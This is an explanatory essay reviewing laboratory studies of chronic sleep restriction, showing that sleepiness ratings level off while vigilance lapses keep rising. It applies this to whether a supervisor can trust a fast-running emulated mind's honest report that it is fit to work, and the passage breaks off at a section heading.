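# Failure of self-assessment under chronic sleep restriction, and what it means for trusting an emulated mind's report that it is fit to work

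## Short sleep, fitness to work and emulated minds

People who sleep too little for days or weeks get steadily worse at tasks that need attention, and they tend not to notice how much worse. This makes it hard for a supervisor deciding whether a tired worker should continue to know how much weight to give the worker's own report of being fit.

Some employers include workers' self-assessments in their fatigue procedures. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, has a staff fact sheet called *Karolinska Sleepiness Scale* that encourages people to rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9 before they leave home for work. A score of 6 or 7 puts them in an "amber zone", where they should watch themselves for symptoms of fatigue, nap if they can and consider caffeine, and someone should organise supervisory checks. These precautions depend on the worker's own rating, so a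 signaller who feels like a 5 falls below the amber zone even if their reactions have become very slow.

*Chronic sleep restriction* means sleeping less than one needs night after night. *Total sleep deprivation* means staying awake for one or more whole nights. Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges (2003) point out in their review *Sleep debt* that a sleepless night disturbs the body's regulation of sleep and waking once, while a run of short nights disturbs it repeatedly, so findings about one may not apply to the other. Restriction is also very common. In a survey the review cites, about a fifth of more than 1.1 million Americans reported sleeping 6.5 hours or less a night. In the laboratory, researchers control *time in bed*, the hours they allow for sleep. Actual sleep is somewhat shorter, because people take time to fall asleep and they wake during the night.

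### Measuring alertness and sleepiness

The most widely used test of alertness is the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), which usually lasts ten minutes. In their version, described in *Maximizing PVT Sensitivity*, Basner and Dinges (2011) have the person watch a red box on a screen. At an unpredictable moment two to ten seconds after each response, a yellow counter appears and starts counting milliseconds. The person presses a button to stop it, and the reaction time stays on the screen for one second.

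For example, the counter might appear after four seconds, and the person stops it at 260 milliseconds. It appears again nine seconds later, and they stop it at 245. Three seconds after that, it appears again and they stop it at 710. The last response is a *lapse*, which means any response slower than 500 milliseconds. Pressing when no counter is showing, or within 100 milliseconds of its appearance, counts as a false start and brings up a warning. If 30 seconds go by without a press, the computer plays a sound to alert the person. The gaps average about six seconds, so a full test has about 95 trials.

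Practice and talent make little difference to the score, so researchers can give the test every two hours for days and attribute most of the change in scores to alertness. A person retested in the same state also scores about the same (the test-retest correlation for lapses is above 0.8).

Basner and Dinges recommend lapses and response speed as the main measures and advise against the mean and median reaction time. They explain the effect of sleep loss as a contest between an involuntary drive to fall asleep and an effort to stay awake. This makes attention unstable, with long delays occurring at random among ordinary responses. If someone responds nine times in 250 milliseconds and once in five seconds, the mean is 725 milliseconds, which resembles none of the ten responses. Researchers therefore often use response speed, which is one divided by the reaction time in seconds. The nine quick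 responses score 4.0 each and the slow one 0.2, for an average of 3.62, so one very long delay affects the average much less.

The PVT displays each reaction time for one second, so by the end of the test the person has seen nearly a hundred of their own. This matters for self-assessment because anyone who then misjudges how they did does so despite having seen their results.

Researchers measure sleepiness by asking people to rate it. The Stanford Sleepiness Scale (SSS) is a single rating from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (about to fall asleep). On the Wisconsin Sleep Cohort's form, *Stanford Sleepiness Scale* (2021), people read the whole scale and check the level that best fits their state at that moment. Level 4 reads "a little foggy, not at peak, let down", and level 6 includes "fighting sleep; woozy". Level 2, "could function at a high level, but not quite at peak", is partly a claim about what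 the person could do, although the scale is a rating of how the person feels.

The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), which Åkerstedt and Gillberg introduced in 1990, has nine levels and focuses more closely on how sleepy a person feels. It runs from 1, extremely alert, through 5, neither alert nor sleepy, to 9, very sleepy and fighting sleep. The top levels differ in how much effort it takes to stay awake. At 7 a person is sleepy but stays awake without effort, and at 8 it takes some effort. On the form in *Karolinska Sleepiness Scale* (2021), from Canada's BC Forest Safety Council, people rate their sleepiness over the previous five minutes. Network Rail instead asks how alert people feel right now, which is a slightly different question, because someone who nodded off four minutes ago may feel fully awake when answering.

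### How sleepy, how well, and which errors

A worker who says "I am fine" might mean "I don't feel sleepy", "I have been doing the job well" or "I haven't made any mistakes". People treat these as the same claim in conversation, and often in discussions of sleep loss too.

A *sleepiness rating* reports how sleepy a person feels. A researcher may find that it no longer matches the person's lapses on the PVT, but someone who feels like a 4 and circles 4 has reported the feeling correctly. The mistake occurs when somebody treats that 4 as a measure of fitness to work.

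A *performance judgement* is a person's rating of how well they did, or will do, on a task, which can be wrong. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) measured it separately from sleepiness by asking two questions after every test, each answered on a nine-point scale: "How sleepy are you right now?" and "How did you perform on the test?" *Calibration* is the match between judged and measured performance. If you expect to remember eight words out of ten and remember five, you are overconfident and fairly poorly calibrated.

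Calibration is hard to measure from self-ratings because a rating depends on both the score people think they got and how good they think that score is. Sundelin and colleagues give the example of a participant who gets 80% of the answers right and rates their performance a 7. The participant may have guessed 80% exactly and thought it deserved a 7, or may have believed the score was 95% but thought the test was so easy that 95% deserved only a 7. Tired people may also judge themselves by a lower standard, so "I did well" can mean "well for someone who was up all night". A supervisor who hears it can't tell which standard the worker used.

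*Error awareness* is noticing a particular mistake as one makes it. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) explain in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* that studies of it require participants to signal each error they make. Experimenters can then separate the errors participants noticed from those they missed.

Evidence about any one of these doesn't settle the others. A clerk at the end of a bad week might enter 200 records, get twelve wrong and catch three. If the clerk then says "probably a dozen mistakes, I'm exhausted", the overall judgement is accurate, but nine wrong records are still in the file. Another clerk might catch and correct every slip and still insist that the work went badly because it felt like a struggle.

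Sundelin and colleagues explain that people's overall judgements of how they did on a task lean more on general beliefs, such as the belief that a person who has slept badly will do badly. Judgements about single items may depend more on how easy each one felt. Someone with sound beliefs about sleep loss could therefore judge their overall performance sensibly while having little sense of which answers were wrong.

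Experiments have found such splits. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, participants who had lost part of their sleep did worse on an attention test, reported trying harder, and correctly rated their performance as worse. But Sundelin and colleagues describe an experiment by Boardman and colleagues in which three nights of restricted sleep made people less aware of their errors, while a single sleepless night did not. So when sleepiness ratings stay flat as performance falls, the feeling of sleepiness has failed as a guide to performance. The same people might have answered more accurately if asked directly how well they had done.

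### The belief that people adapt to short nights

Before the controlled experiments of 1997 and 2003, many researchers believed that people get used to sleeping less. They relied on studies, mostly from before 1980, whose participants were supposed to sleep between 4.3 and 6 hours a night for six days or more. Several of these studies concluded that short nights did little or no harm to daytime performance, and some found the same for sleepiness or mood. Van Dongen and colleagues harshly criticize the methods. Many of the reports from before 1965 were close to anecdotal, with too few people and no control groups. Later researchers often failed to make sure that participants kept to the schedule, or used infrequent and insensitive tests, and few kept people in a laboratory where staff could rule out extra sleep and coffee. Most of these faults would hide real impairment, since naps and coffee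 can mask it and insensitive tests can miss it. Even then, some evidence pointed the other way. Pilcher and Huffcutt concluded in a 1996 meta-analysis that partial sleep loss affected functioning more than total deprivation did.

The British sleep researcher James Horne proposed a theory that divides the night into *core* sleep, the first few hours, rich in the slow brain waves of deep sleep, and *optional* sleep, which merely "fills the tedious hours of darkness until sunrise". Core sleep repairs the day's wear on the brain and, according to the theory, is all a person needs to function properly. Horne at first put it at four to five hours a night. According to Van Dongen and colleagues, who are critics of the theory, he later raised the figure to six hours of good, uninterrupted sleep for most adults, after new evidence of impairment at the lower figure. They prefer the idea of a *basal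 sleep need*, which averages about eight hours. Both sides accept that people differ a good deal, and they disagree mainly about where the threshold lies.

An experiment can address this dispute, because if six hours is enough, two weeks of six-hour nights should not impair performance. Horne also allowed that losing optional sleep might cause some daytime sleepiness, so under his theory a worker could feel sleepy and still work perfectly well. *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (2003) aimed to inform the debate over whether people can cut their sleep for long periods without consequences. It found something closer to the reverse of Horne's sleepy but capable worker, as performance kept getting worse while sleepiness ratings barely changed.

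Drake and colleagues made a more careful argument for adaptation in 2001. They compared one night without sleep, two nights with four hours in bed, and four nights with six hours in bed. Against a norm of eight hours a night, each schedule amounts to a loss of eight hours of sleep. Performance fell most after the sleepless night and least after the four six-hour nights. They inferred that some mechanism compensated for the loss when it built up slowly.

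Van Dongen and colleagues object that the sums treat time in bed as sleep, and also assume that lost hours simply add up and that eight hours in bed meets everyone's need. The first objection is stronger than it may seem. In their own laboratory, people slept for about 84% of an eight-hour night in bed, 91% of a six-hour night and 97% of a four-hour night, because people who are short of sleep spend less of their time in bed awake. If Drake's participants slept in the same proportions, they lost about 6.7 hours of sleep over the sleepless night, 5.7 over the two four-hour nights and 5.0 over the four six-hour nights. Their impairment ranked in the same order, so the ranking alone is weak evidence for adaptation, though this doesn't rule adaptation out.

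### Emulated minds

An *emulated mind*, or emulation, is a hypothetical computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. *Whole Brain Emulation*, on the reasoning and artificial intelligence web forum LessWrong, describes the proposal as transferring the information in a brain to a computer and running the brain there as a simulation. Nobody has done this for a human being. An emulation might be able to run faster than a biological brain, copy itself and use backups. A backup, or *saved state*, is a stored copy of the mind at one moment, from which its operators can restart it. *Subjective time* is time as the emulation experiences it, which may run faster than time outside.

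A faithful enough copy of a brain might well need sleep, and an emulation's supervisors would then face the railway manager's problem, with sleep loss building up much faster by their clock. If the emulation runs at fifty times human speed, a supervisor who goes home for eight hours is away for 400 subjective hours, or nearly seventeen days. That is longer than the two weeks of short nights in the 2003 experiment. Even a half-hour lunch break comes to 25 subjective hours, enough for the emulation to work through a night without sleeping. Constant watching would not help much either, since a person can follow only a small fraction of what a mind at that speed does and may have several copies to supervise. The easiest check is to ask the emulation how it is doing, and a busy supervisor would be tempted to rely on the answer alone.

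## What two weeks of short nights do to performance and to ratings of sleepiness

Most of what researchers know about how many short nights in a row affect people comes from three laboratory experiments, one published in 1997 and two in 2003. Performance got worse in all three, but the sleepiness ratings were less consistent. The ratings don't support the popular claim that tired people have no idea they are tired.

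### Seven nights at five hours

Dinges and colleagues (1997), in *Cumulative sleepiness, mood disturbance, and psychomotor vigilance performance decrements*, cut the sleep of 16 healthy young adults by a third, to an average of 4.98 hours a night for seven nights. Participants slept in the laboratory, where staff and wrist-worn movement monitors tracked their sleep. At 10 a.m., 4 p.m. and 10 p.m. each day, they rated their sleepiness on the SSS, answered questions about their mood and took a set of short tests, including the PVT.

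Lapses became longer and more frequent, and participants rated themselves sleepier, more tense, more confused and more mentally exhausted. The ratings tended to change about a day before performance did, so a worker who reports feeling noticeably worse could give a supervisor about a day's warning of lapses.

Ratings and lapses worsened most over the first two days and the last two, and less in between. Dinges and colleagues concluded that sleepiness had not reached a steady level after a week, though an experimenter who stopped on the fifth day might have thought that the participants had adapted. Those who stayed on short nights for longer remained sleepy and impaired.

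All 16 people had short nights and were compared with their own earlier days. There was no control group that spent the same week in the laboratory and slept normally. This matters more for the ratings than for the lapses, because practice barely affects the PVT, while a week of confinement and repeated tests could make even well-rested people feel tense and exhausted.

Dinges and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Carskadon and Dement, which measured how quickly people on short nights fell asleep when they lay down during the day. The daily rise in lapses in the later experiment closely matched the daily fall in time to fall asleep in the earlier one (a correlation of −0.95). This is weaker support than it looks, because any two measures that change steadily over the same few days will correlate strongly.

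### Fourteen nights at four, six or eight hours

Dinges also worked on the two-week experiment of 2003 at the University of Pennsylvania, which doubled the number of nights and added a comparison group. Van Dongen and colleagues recruited 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 and randomly assigned 35 of them to four hours in bed (13 people), six hours (13) or eight hours (nine) for 14 nights. Everyone got up at 7:30 a.m., so the four-hour group went to bed at 3:30 a.m. The other 13 participants went three nights without sleep in a separate experiment, so they are useful for comparison, but the comparison is not randomized. Staff allowed no naps and used blood and urine tests to make sure that nobody took caffeine, alcohol or tobacco. Participants took the PVT every two hours while awake.

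Lapses increased over the two weeks, fastest in the four-hour group and more slowly in the six-hour group. In the eight-hour group, Van Dongen and colleagues found a very small but statistically significant rise. But Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a scheduling company's summary of the experiment, gives a different analysis of the same nine people, in which their rate of increase is not distinguishable from zero. Eight hours in bed came to only about 6.7 hours of sleep, which Van Dongen and colleagues acknowledge may have been slightly too little for some of them. If so, everyone began the experiment a little short of sleep, and short nights impair performance more than the figures suggest.

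After 14 nights, the six-hour group had as many lapses as the sleepless group had after one night, and did about as badly on a task of matching symbols to digits. Only the four-hour group reached the level of two sleepless nights on those two tests. On mental addition and subtraction, even the four-hour group only reached the level of one sleepless night. People often repeat that two weeks of six-hour nights are as bad as two nights without sleep because the paper's abstract groups the conditions together, putting the deficits from six hours or less at "up to" two sleepless nights.

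Sleepiness ratings changed differently from performance. Soon reports that the SSS rose by about one point over the 14 nights in both short-sleep groups, while three nights without sleep raised it by more than two points. The rate of increase did not differ significantly between the four-hour and six-hour groups on either the SSS (p = 0.75) or the KSS (p = 0.22).

The timing of the rise in ratings is as important as its size. The researchers fitted the change with a curve of the form *b* × *t*^θ, where *t* is the number of days. If θ is 1, the ratings rise in a straight line, and if it is close to 0, nearly all of the change comes on the first day. For the SSS, θ was 0.86 during total sleep deprivation but only 0.24 during the short nights. Since 14^0.24 is about 1.9, more than half of the two-week rise had already happened after one night. If the full rise is one point, the ratings rose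 by less than 0.04 a night over the remaining 13 nights. The KSS curve was flatter still (θ = 0.16), with about two-thirds of the rise on the first day, compared with one-fourteenth for a straight line.

A supervisor who collected these ratings would therefore see them rise from about 2 to about 3 early in the first week and then stay there, while the lapses kept increasing.

The ratings did not separate the two groups, but with only 13 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The KSS result leaves more room for one than the SSS result does. The same people's lapses did differ between the groups, so the ratings were at least much less sensitive than the lapses. The researchers went further and suggested that participants were largely unaware of their growing deficits, although participants rated only how sleepy they felt.

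Nobody in the experiment risked their job by reporting sleepiness. A driver or a nurse may have reasons to play down how tired they are, and Soon rightly warns that the laboratory ratings don't show what workers would report with real workloads, caffeine and social pressure.

Like the ratings, *delta power* leveled off. Delta power is the strength of the slow brain waves of deep sleep, measured by electroencephalogram (EEG). It increases after a long time awake, and sleep researchers treat it as a standard sign of how much the brain needs sleep. During the 14 short nights, it responded at first and then barely changed. By contrast, in people who had been awake for 88 hours, it reached 172% of its normal level in the first four hours of recovery sleep.

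Van Dongen and colleagues found something similar during the day, when they recorded participants' EEG as they stared at a dot for five minutes. They measured theta waves, which they took as an objective marker of sleepiness. Theta changed over the two weeks, but no differently with four hours of sleep than with eight. Only six people in each group had usable recordings, so this is weak evidence by itself. Together with the delta result, though, it is a reason to doubt that the ratings were flat because participants answered carelessly. The process that produces the feeling of sleepiness may itself level off.

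### Commercial drivers at three to nine hours

Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003), in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, studied 66 people with commercial driver's licences, a more useful group for questions about work than the usual students in their twenties. They were 24 to 62 years old, and 16 were women. After three days with eight hours in bed, they had three, five, seven or nine hours for seven nights, depending on their group, and then eight hours again for three recovery nights. They always got up at 7 a.m. Four times a day they took the PVT and rated their sleepiness on the SSS. The researchers lost some of the PVT data to technical problems, which left 13 to 16 people in each group.

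| Time in bed | Actual sleep per night | Lapses over the seven days | SSS ratings over the seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 2.87 hours | Rose steadily, above baseline from day 3 | Rose, above baseline from day 2 |
| 5 hours | 4.66 hours | Rose, above baseline on days 6 and 7 | No significant change |
| 7 hours | 6.28 hours | No significant change | No significant change |
| 9 hours | 7.93 hours | No significant change | No significant change |

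The five-hour group is the worrying one because its members had more lapses by the end of the week but did not report being significantly sleepier. Belenky and colleagues had told all participants in advance which schedule they would follow. Those assigned five hours a night presumably expected to feel sleepy, which makes the lack of a significant increase in their ratings more surprising.

In the three-hour group, sleepiness ratings were higher on days 5 and 6 than on day 1, so people on very short nights do notice that they keep getting sleepier after the first night. But no group's average rating went above 3. Even after a week on less than three hours of sleep a night, the average driver reported feeling more alert than "a little foggy".

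Belenky and colleagues also found that the fastest 10% of responses slowed in both the three-hour and five-hour groups. Occasional lapses should have left these responses as fast as before, so lapses alone don't explain the slowing.

### Whether performance settles at a lower level

The two 2003 experiments differ on what happens after the first few days. In the Pennsylvania experiment, lapses kept accumulating almost linearly for two weeks. Belenky and colleagues thought performance in their five-hour and seven-hour groups had dropped at first and then stabilized. Only their three-hour group kept getting worse.

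They interpret this as the brain adapting to short sleep. With more than about four hours a night, they think, it can hold steady at a reduced capacity, but undoing the change takes more than a few normal nights. They note the resemblance to Horne's core sleep, but they think that amount of sleep only keeps capacity from falling further.

The Pennsylvania six-hour group is a good test of this account. The four-hour group slept about 3.9 hours a night, just under the proposed threshold, so their performance would be expected to keep declining whether or not the account is right. The six-hour group slept about 5.5 hours, well over the threshold and more than Belenky's five-hour group got. If the account were right, their performance should have levelled off within the first week, but it was still getting worse in the second.

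Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the experiments. A slow decline is hard to see over seven days, particularly if it pauses in the middle, as it did in 1997. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compares the two weeks directly. In the first week, lapses rose equally fast in a 5-hour group and a 6.5-hour group. In the second week, they rose more than two and a half times as fast as in the first in the 5-hour group and at about the same rate as in the first in the 6.5-hour group, with no sign of levelling off in either. A seven-day experiment would not have shown the difference between the groups.

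Statistical power is probably the larger problem. Belenky and colleagues compared individual days with one another, using a test that guards against false positives from many comparisons. For the five-hour group, two days had to differ by almost four lapses for the difference to count as significant. If that group had kept adding half a lapse a day from day 3 to day 7, the total increase would have been only two lapses, too small for the test to detect. The Pennsylvania researchers estimated a trend across all 14 days, which detects slow change much better, and they tested people about twice as often.

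The five-hour group's lapses first rose significantly above baseline on days 6 and 7, the last two days of restriction, which is odd for a group that had supposedly stabilized. The evidence for the seven-hour group is even weaker. Its response speed was not significantly below baseline on any of the seven restricted days, only on the second and third recovery days, when everyone was back to eight hours in bed. This could be a lasting effect of mildly short nights or boredom after two weeks of testing. The nine-hour group did not slow, which counts somewhat against boredom.

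The effect of age is harder to judge. The drivers were as old as 62, while nobody in the Pennsylvania study was older than 38. If short nights impair older people's attention less, an older group would decline more gradually and look more stable. The five-hour group had only 13 drivers, too few to check this well. The spread in their response speeds also grew by about half between baseline and day 5, while the spread in the nine-hour group shrank slightly. A flat average could therefore include some drivers who were coping and others who were getting steadily worse.

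Banks, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term influence of sleep/wake history on the dynamic neurobehavioural response*, gave 62 healthy adults four hours in bed for five nights, then one night of anything from no sleep to 12 hours in bed, then five more nights at four hours. Eight other people had ten hours every night. In the sleep-restricted group, lapses rose in a nearly straight line over the first five days. They kept rising during the second period, though more slowly overall, and the night in between made surprisingly little difference to their course.

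The slower rise in the second period slightly supports Belenky and colleagues by suggesting that the decline may eventually level off. But Banks and colleagues regard the idea that people can cut back on sleep without harm as refuted. They cite the 2003 driver study as evidence of a steady build-up of impairment, though Belenky and colleagues interpreted their own five-hour and seven-hour groups differently. Because Banks and colleagues used four-hour nights, near the proposed threshold, their results don't show what happens at five or six hours.

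Both sides do seem to agree that something changes below four hours in bed. Van Dongen and Dinges (2003) reported on nine more people who had two hours in bed a night. Their lapses were worse than predicted by a formula that worked for the four-, six- and eight-hour groups.

According to Soon, the disagreement over stabilization is unresolved. That is fair for seven-hour nights, but the evidence from five-hour nights counts against stabilization, because people who stayed on that schedule for a second week got worse faster. A plateau might still appear after a month or two, since lapses can't increase forever. Even if Belenky's view is right, it gives a supervisor little reassurance, because a worker who has "got used to" five hours has stabilized at a slower speed.

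### Sleepiness ratings in later experiments

Later studies mostly confirm that ratings rise early and then slow down, though in some of them the ratings changed considerably more than in the Pennsylvania experiment. In the experiment by Banks and colleagues, KSS ratings levelled off sooner than lapses did. Slow-wave energy, a measure closely related to delta power, also barely changed between the first and fifth short nights. But KSS ratings rose again during the second five-day period, and Banks and colleagues describe the ratings and the lapses as broadly in agreement. The same people gave much higher ratings after a night with no sleep at all, so they had not already reached the top of the scale.

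| Experiment | Time in bed | Short nights | Change in performance | Change in sleepiness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinges and colleagues | about 5 hours of sleep | 7 | More and longer lapses, still worsening at the end | SSS rose, about a day ahead of performance |
| Pennsylvania, 2003 | 6 hours | 14 | Lapses reached the level of one sleepless night | SSS up about 1 point, mostly early |
| Pennsylvania, 2003 | 4 hours | 14 | Lapses reached the level of two sleepless nights | SSS up about 1 point, mostly early |
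| Pennsylvania, 2003 | none | 3 | Lapses rose much faster | SSS up more than 2 points, in a nearly straight line |
| Belenky and colleagues | 5 hours | 7 | More lapses by days 6 and 7 | No significant change in SSS |
| Belenky and colleagues | 3 hours | 7 | Lapses rose steadily | SSS rose |
| Banks and colleagues | 4 hours | 5 + 5 | Lapses rose in a nearly straight line, then more slowly | KSS rose, but levelled off sooner |

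*Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness*, a study of a large group of women, reviews how sleepiness ratings changed in earlier experiments. In most of them, ratings jumped after the first short night and then rose modestly. But Lo and colleagues found no significant change after the first six-hour night, then strong cumulative increases from the second night on.

Self-rated alertness fell most in a three-week experiment reported in *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase*. The average rating of people short of sleep dropped from 81 in the first week to 53 in the third, while their mean reaction time rose from 369 to 1,511 milliseconds. A comparison group's ratings hardly moved, from 65 to 63, although its mean reaction time also rose, from 322 to 593 milliseconds. Ratings can therefore fall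 a long way during chronic sleep loss, but participants in this experiment were awake for very long stretches between sleeps, and the Pennsylvania results suggest that people feel a long stretch awake much more keenly than a run of short nights. The mean reaction times are also hard to interpret, since a few very long delays can dominate them.

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of short sleep from those of long time awake by shortening sleep without lengthening the time awake. According to a news report on Earth.com, *Sleep deprivation impacts performance even if you don’t feel it*, nine adults lived on 20-hour days for 32 days with 4.67 hours of sleep in each, the equivalent of about 5.5 hours in a normal day. They had five times as many lapses as eight people who slept the equivalent of eight hours. Those who said they felt alert did no better than those who said they felt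 tired. That last comparison is weak evidence because it involves only nine people, but it would worry anyone who uses self-ratings to decide which workers need rest.

Live Science's *Lack of Sleep Slows You Down* reports similar results on a task quite unlike the PVT. Participants in Duffy's experiment had to find important information in a visual display. They became slower as the weeks of short sleep went on, but rated themselves only slightly sleepier than in their first, well-rested week.

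Ratings seem to track performance better when good and bad nights alternate. In *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions*, crews on a 45-day simulated space mission did worse on the PVT after five-hour nights than after eight-hour nights, and they also rated themselves as more fatigued. They had a recent good night to compare with, unlike someone in the second week of unbroken short nights.

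The same study found no significant difference in performance between short and long nights among the best-performing third of participants. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction* similarly found that lapses rose in the more vulnerable of 15 young men but not in the less vulnerable. However, it measured vulnerability by how much each man's lapses had increased by the last short night, so the more vulnerable men were bound to show an increase.

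The findings from sleep recordings have been replicated more consistently than those from sleepiness ratings. In *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction*, young adults went through two rounds of short nights, and the researchers found little sign that the drive to sleep built up from night to night or from one round to the next. The researchers note that this agrees with both the Pennsylvania experiment and Banks and colleagues. A normal-looking sleep recording is therefore no better than a moderate sleepiness rating as evidence that someone has adjusted to short nights.

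Outside the laboratory, a short test may also miss the problem. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* followed people whose sleep debt built up over the working week. On Friday they reacted about as quickly as well-rested people in the first ten minutes of testing and were significantly slower only in the last ten. A worker who feels fine on Friday and passes a quick check at the start of a shift could still react slowly later that day.

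## What a sleepiness rating measures and why it stops rising

The Pennsylvania researchers concluded from the flat sleepiness ratings that participants were "largely unaware" of their growing deficits, but they never asked participants about their performance. Someone who circles 3 for sleepiness may still know that their reactions have slowed.

The conclusion depends on two further assumptions. A rating of 3 has to mean the same thing on day 12 as on day 2. People also have to judge their performance mainly by how sleepy they feel, rather than by the results on the screen, the mistakes they catch or their beliefs about short sleep. The second is doubtful, because everyone in the four-hour group knew how little they were sleeping, and most people believe that this does harm.

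A rough comparison also counts against the conclusion. The six-hour group ended up with about as many lapses as people who had missed one night of sleep. Its SSS ratings rose by about one point, close to the 0.8 to 1 point rise after one sleepless night estimated from the curve the researchers fitted to the sleepless group's ratings (about 40% of that group's three-night rise). The gap between ratings and lapses is clearer in the four-hour group. Its lapses matched those after two sleepless nights, which by the same estimate raise the SSS by about 1.5 points, but its ratings rose by only about one.

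The stronger claim spread anyway. Science News' *Sleep debt exacts deceptive cost* told readers that people with a modest sleep deficit often don't notice their "shrinking thinking capabilities" and don't feel particularly drowsy, though the experiment had measured only the second. *Managing neurobehavioral capability when social expediency trumps biological imperatives* (Spaeth, Goel and Dinges, 2012) states flatly that many adults cannot accurately judge how impaired they are. That may be true, but sleepiness ratings can't establish it.

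The ratings rose early and then nearly stopped rising, while lapses kept increasing. There are at least five possible explanations for this, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Four-hour and six-hour nights | No sleep at all | Return to normal sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling follows a fast process, and performance also follows a slow one | Ratings level off within days, higher in the four-hour group | Ratings rise steeply, then more slowly | Ratings recover before lapses do |
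| People shift their reference point | Ratings level off, higher in the group that is worsening faster | Ratings rise, because people have little time to adjust | Ratings drop below their original level |
| The scale is too coarse | Both groups may stay on the same level | Ratings rise once people have to fight sleep | Ratings return to their original level |
| Ratings reflect readiness to fall asleep | Ratings follow how quickly people fall asleep in the daytime | Ratings rise steeply | Ratings recover when people stop falling asleep so quickly |
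| Monotony causes the lapses | Lapses rise in every group, even the well rested | Lapses rise | Lapses stay high while the dull testing continues |

### A fast process and a slow one

Sleep researchers usually start from the *two-process model*, which combines the daily rhythm of the body clock with a pressure to sleep that builds up during waking and falls during sleep. Phillips, Klerman and Butler (2017), in *Modeling the adenosine system as a modulator of cognitive performance*, use the model's original time constants for this pressure, about 18 hours for the build-up and about four hours for the fall. An 18-hour time constant means that the pressure covers about 63% of the remaining distance to its upper limit in 18 hours awake.

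With constants this short, the pressure soon levels off. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who regularly sleeps eight hours wakes up at 0.09. If they cut down to four hours, they wake up at 0.27 after the first short night and 0.29 after the second, and they never wake above 0.30. The longer days add pressure, but sleep removes pressure faster when there is more of it, so the gain and the loss balance.

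Van Dongen and colleagues calculated that average daytime sleep pressure would settle at about 133% of its normal level with four hours in bed and 112% with six. PVT lapses moved further from these predictions as the days went on. The researchers proposed that an unidentified third process also affects alertness when short nights continue.

According to Soon, lapses rose almost in proportion to *excess wakefulness*, the running total of hours people spent awake beyond about 15.84 a day. By the end of the two weeks, the six-hour group had accumulated about 37 hours and the four-hour group about 60. If the feeling of sleepiness follows the fast pressure while performance also depends on a total like this, ratings will rise quickly and then level off while lapses keep increasing.

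The best evidence for this explanation comes from the recovery night that Banks and colleagues placed between their two runs of four-hour nights. Spending 8, 10 or 12 hours in bed that night brought KSS ratings back to about where they had started, but even 12 hours did not return lapses to their starting level. Each group had only ten or eleven people, so a small remaining rise in sleepiness could have gone undetected. Still, after a run of short nights, a worker could get one good night's sleep, honestly report feeling normal and be measurably impaired.

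This explanation fits total sleep deprivation less well. With an 18-hour time constant, about three-quarters of the rise over three sleepless nights should have happened by the end of the first night, but in the Pennsylvania ratings only about 40% had. Perhaps each step up the scale takes less extra sleep pressure near the top, or perhaps the feeling of sleepiness has a slow component of its own. A slow component would also explain why KSS ratings rose further during the second run of short nights in the experiment by Banks and colleagues.

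The fast process also does not explain why the ratings did not separate the four-hour and six-hour groups, since it predicts a higher plateau for the four-hour group. But that difference would probably be small. *Dose-response relationship between sleep duration and human psychomotor vigilance and subjective alertness* (1999) compared people who had been allowed zero, two, five or eight hours of sleep the night before. At 10 a.m., their SSS ratings were about 0.26 points lower for each extra hour of sleep. Two hours would therefore change the rating by about half a point, which an experiment this small could easily miss.

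In the same comparison, five hours of sleep gave more than 90% of the benefit of eight hours on the PVT, but only about 60% to 70% on the SSS. After one short night, then, people feel worse than their performance would suggest. Ratings may not simply respond sooner than performance does. Their early jump may partly be an overreaction, with lapses catching up later.

Mathematical models can reproduce sleepiness ratings quite well. *Sleepiness is a signal to go to bed* fitted KSS ratings from people who had extended or shortened sleep and then stayed awake for 40 hours. The formula KSS = 0.79 × *D* + 3.4, where *D* is the modelled drive to sleep, accounted for 77% of the variation. But a large part of that variation probably came from the body clock and the 40 hours awake, so the good fit is weak evidence about how ratings change over weeks of short nights.

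### What the slow process might be

The leading candidate involves adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain while a person is awake and declines during sleep. It acts by attaching to receptors on brain cells, and sleep loss increases the number of one kind, the A1 receptor.

Phillips and colleagues turned this into a model. In their model, cells adjust the number of receptors to keep a constant fraction of them occupied. Short nights keep adenosine high, so too many receptors are occupied and the cells make more. With more receptors available, the same amount of adenosine has a larger effect. The equation for the slow part is

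λ × d*R*/d*t* = *B* − γ*R*

where *R* is the concentration of A1 receptors, *B* is the concentration of occupied ones, γ is the target fraction and λ sets the speed. If *B* is larger than γ*R*, the number of receptors grows. Phillips and colleagues began with a λ of 300 hours, or 12.5 days, and their final estimate was close to that. Adenosine itself changes over hours, so the model has both a fast and a slow part. The occupied receptors and the body clock together determine the drive to sleep, and an S-shaped curve converts the drive into lapses.

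The model closely matched average PVT results during sleepless nights, weeks of short nights and recovery. Phillips and colleagues chose the slow time constant partly because performance in a three-week experiment worsened a great deal between the first and second weeks but not significantly after that. On this account, the decline eventually slows.

However, the model explains the growing lapses but not the flat ratings. It uses the same drive for sleepiness and lapses, so it would predict that people on short nights feel sleepier every day. For ratings to stay flat, the feeling would have to depend on something that changes faster, such as adenosine alone, but that is a guess. Phillips and colleagues fitted their model to lapses and sleep times, not to ratings.

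Banks and colleagues thought the adenosine account plausible and concluded that brain injury from short nights could not explain the results by itself. In rodents, long periods awake reduce the number of cells in the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem that helps keep the animal awake. Damage there could impair attention without changing how the brain regulates sleep. But if injury alone explained the results, participants who had zero or two hours in bed on the middle night should have done worse throughout the following five days, and they did not.

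### A shifting reference point

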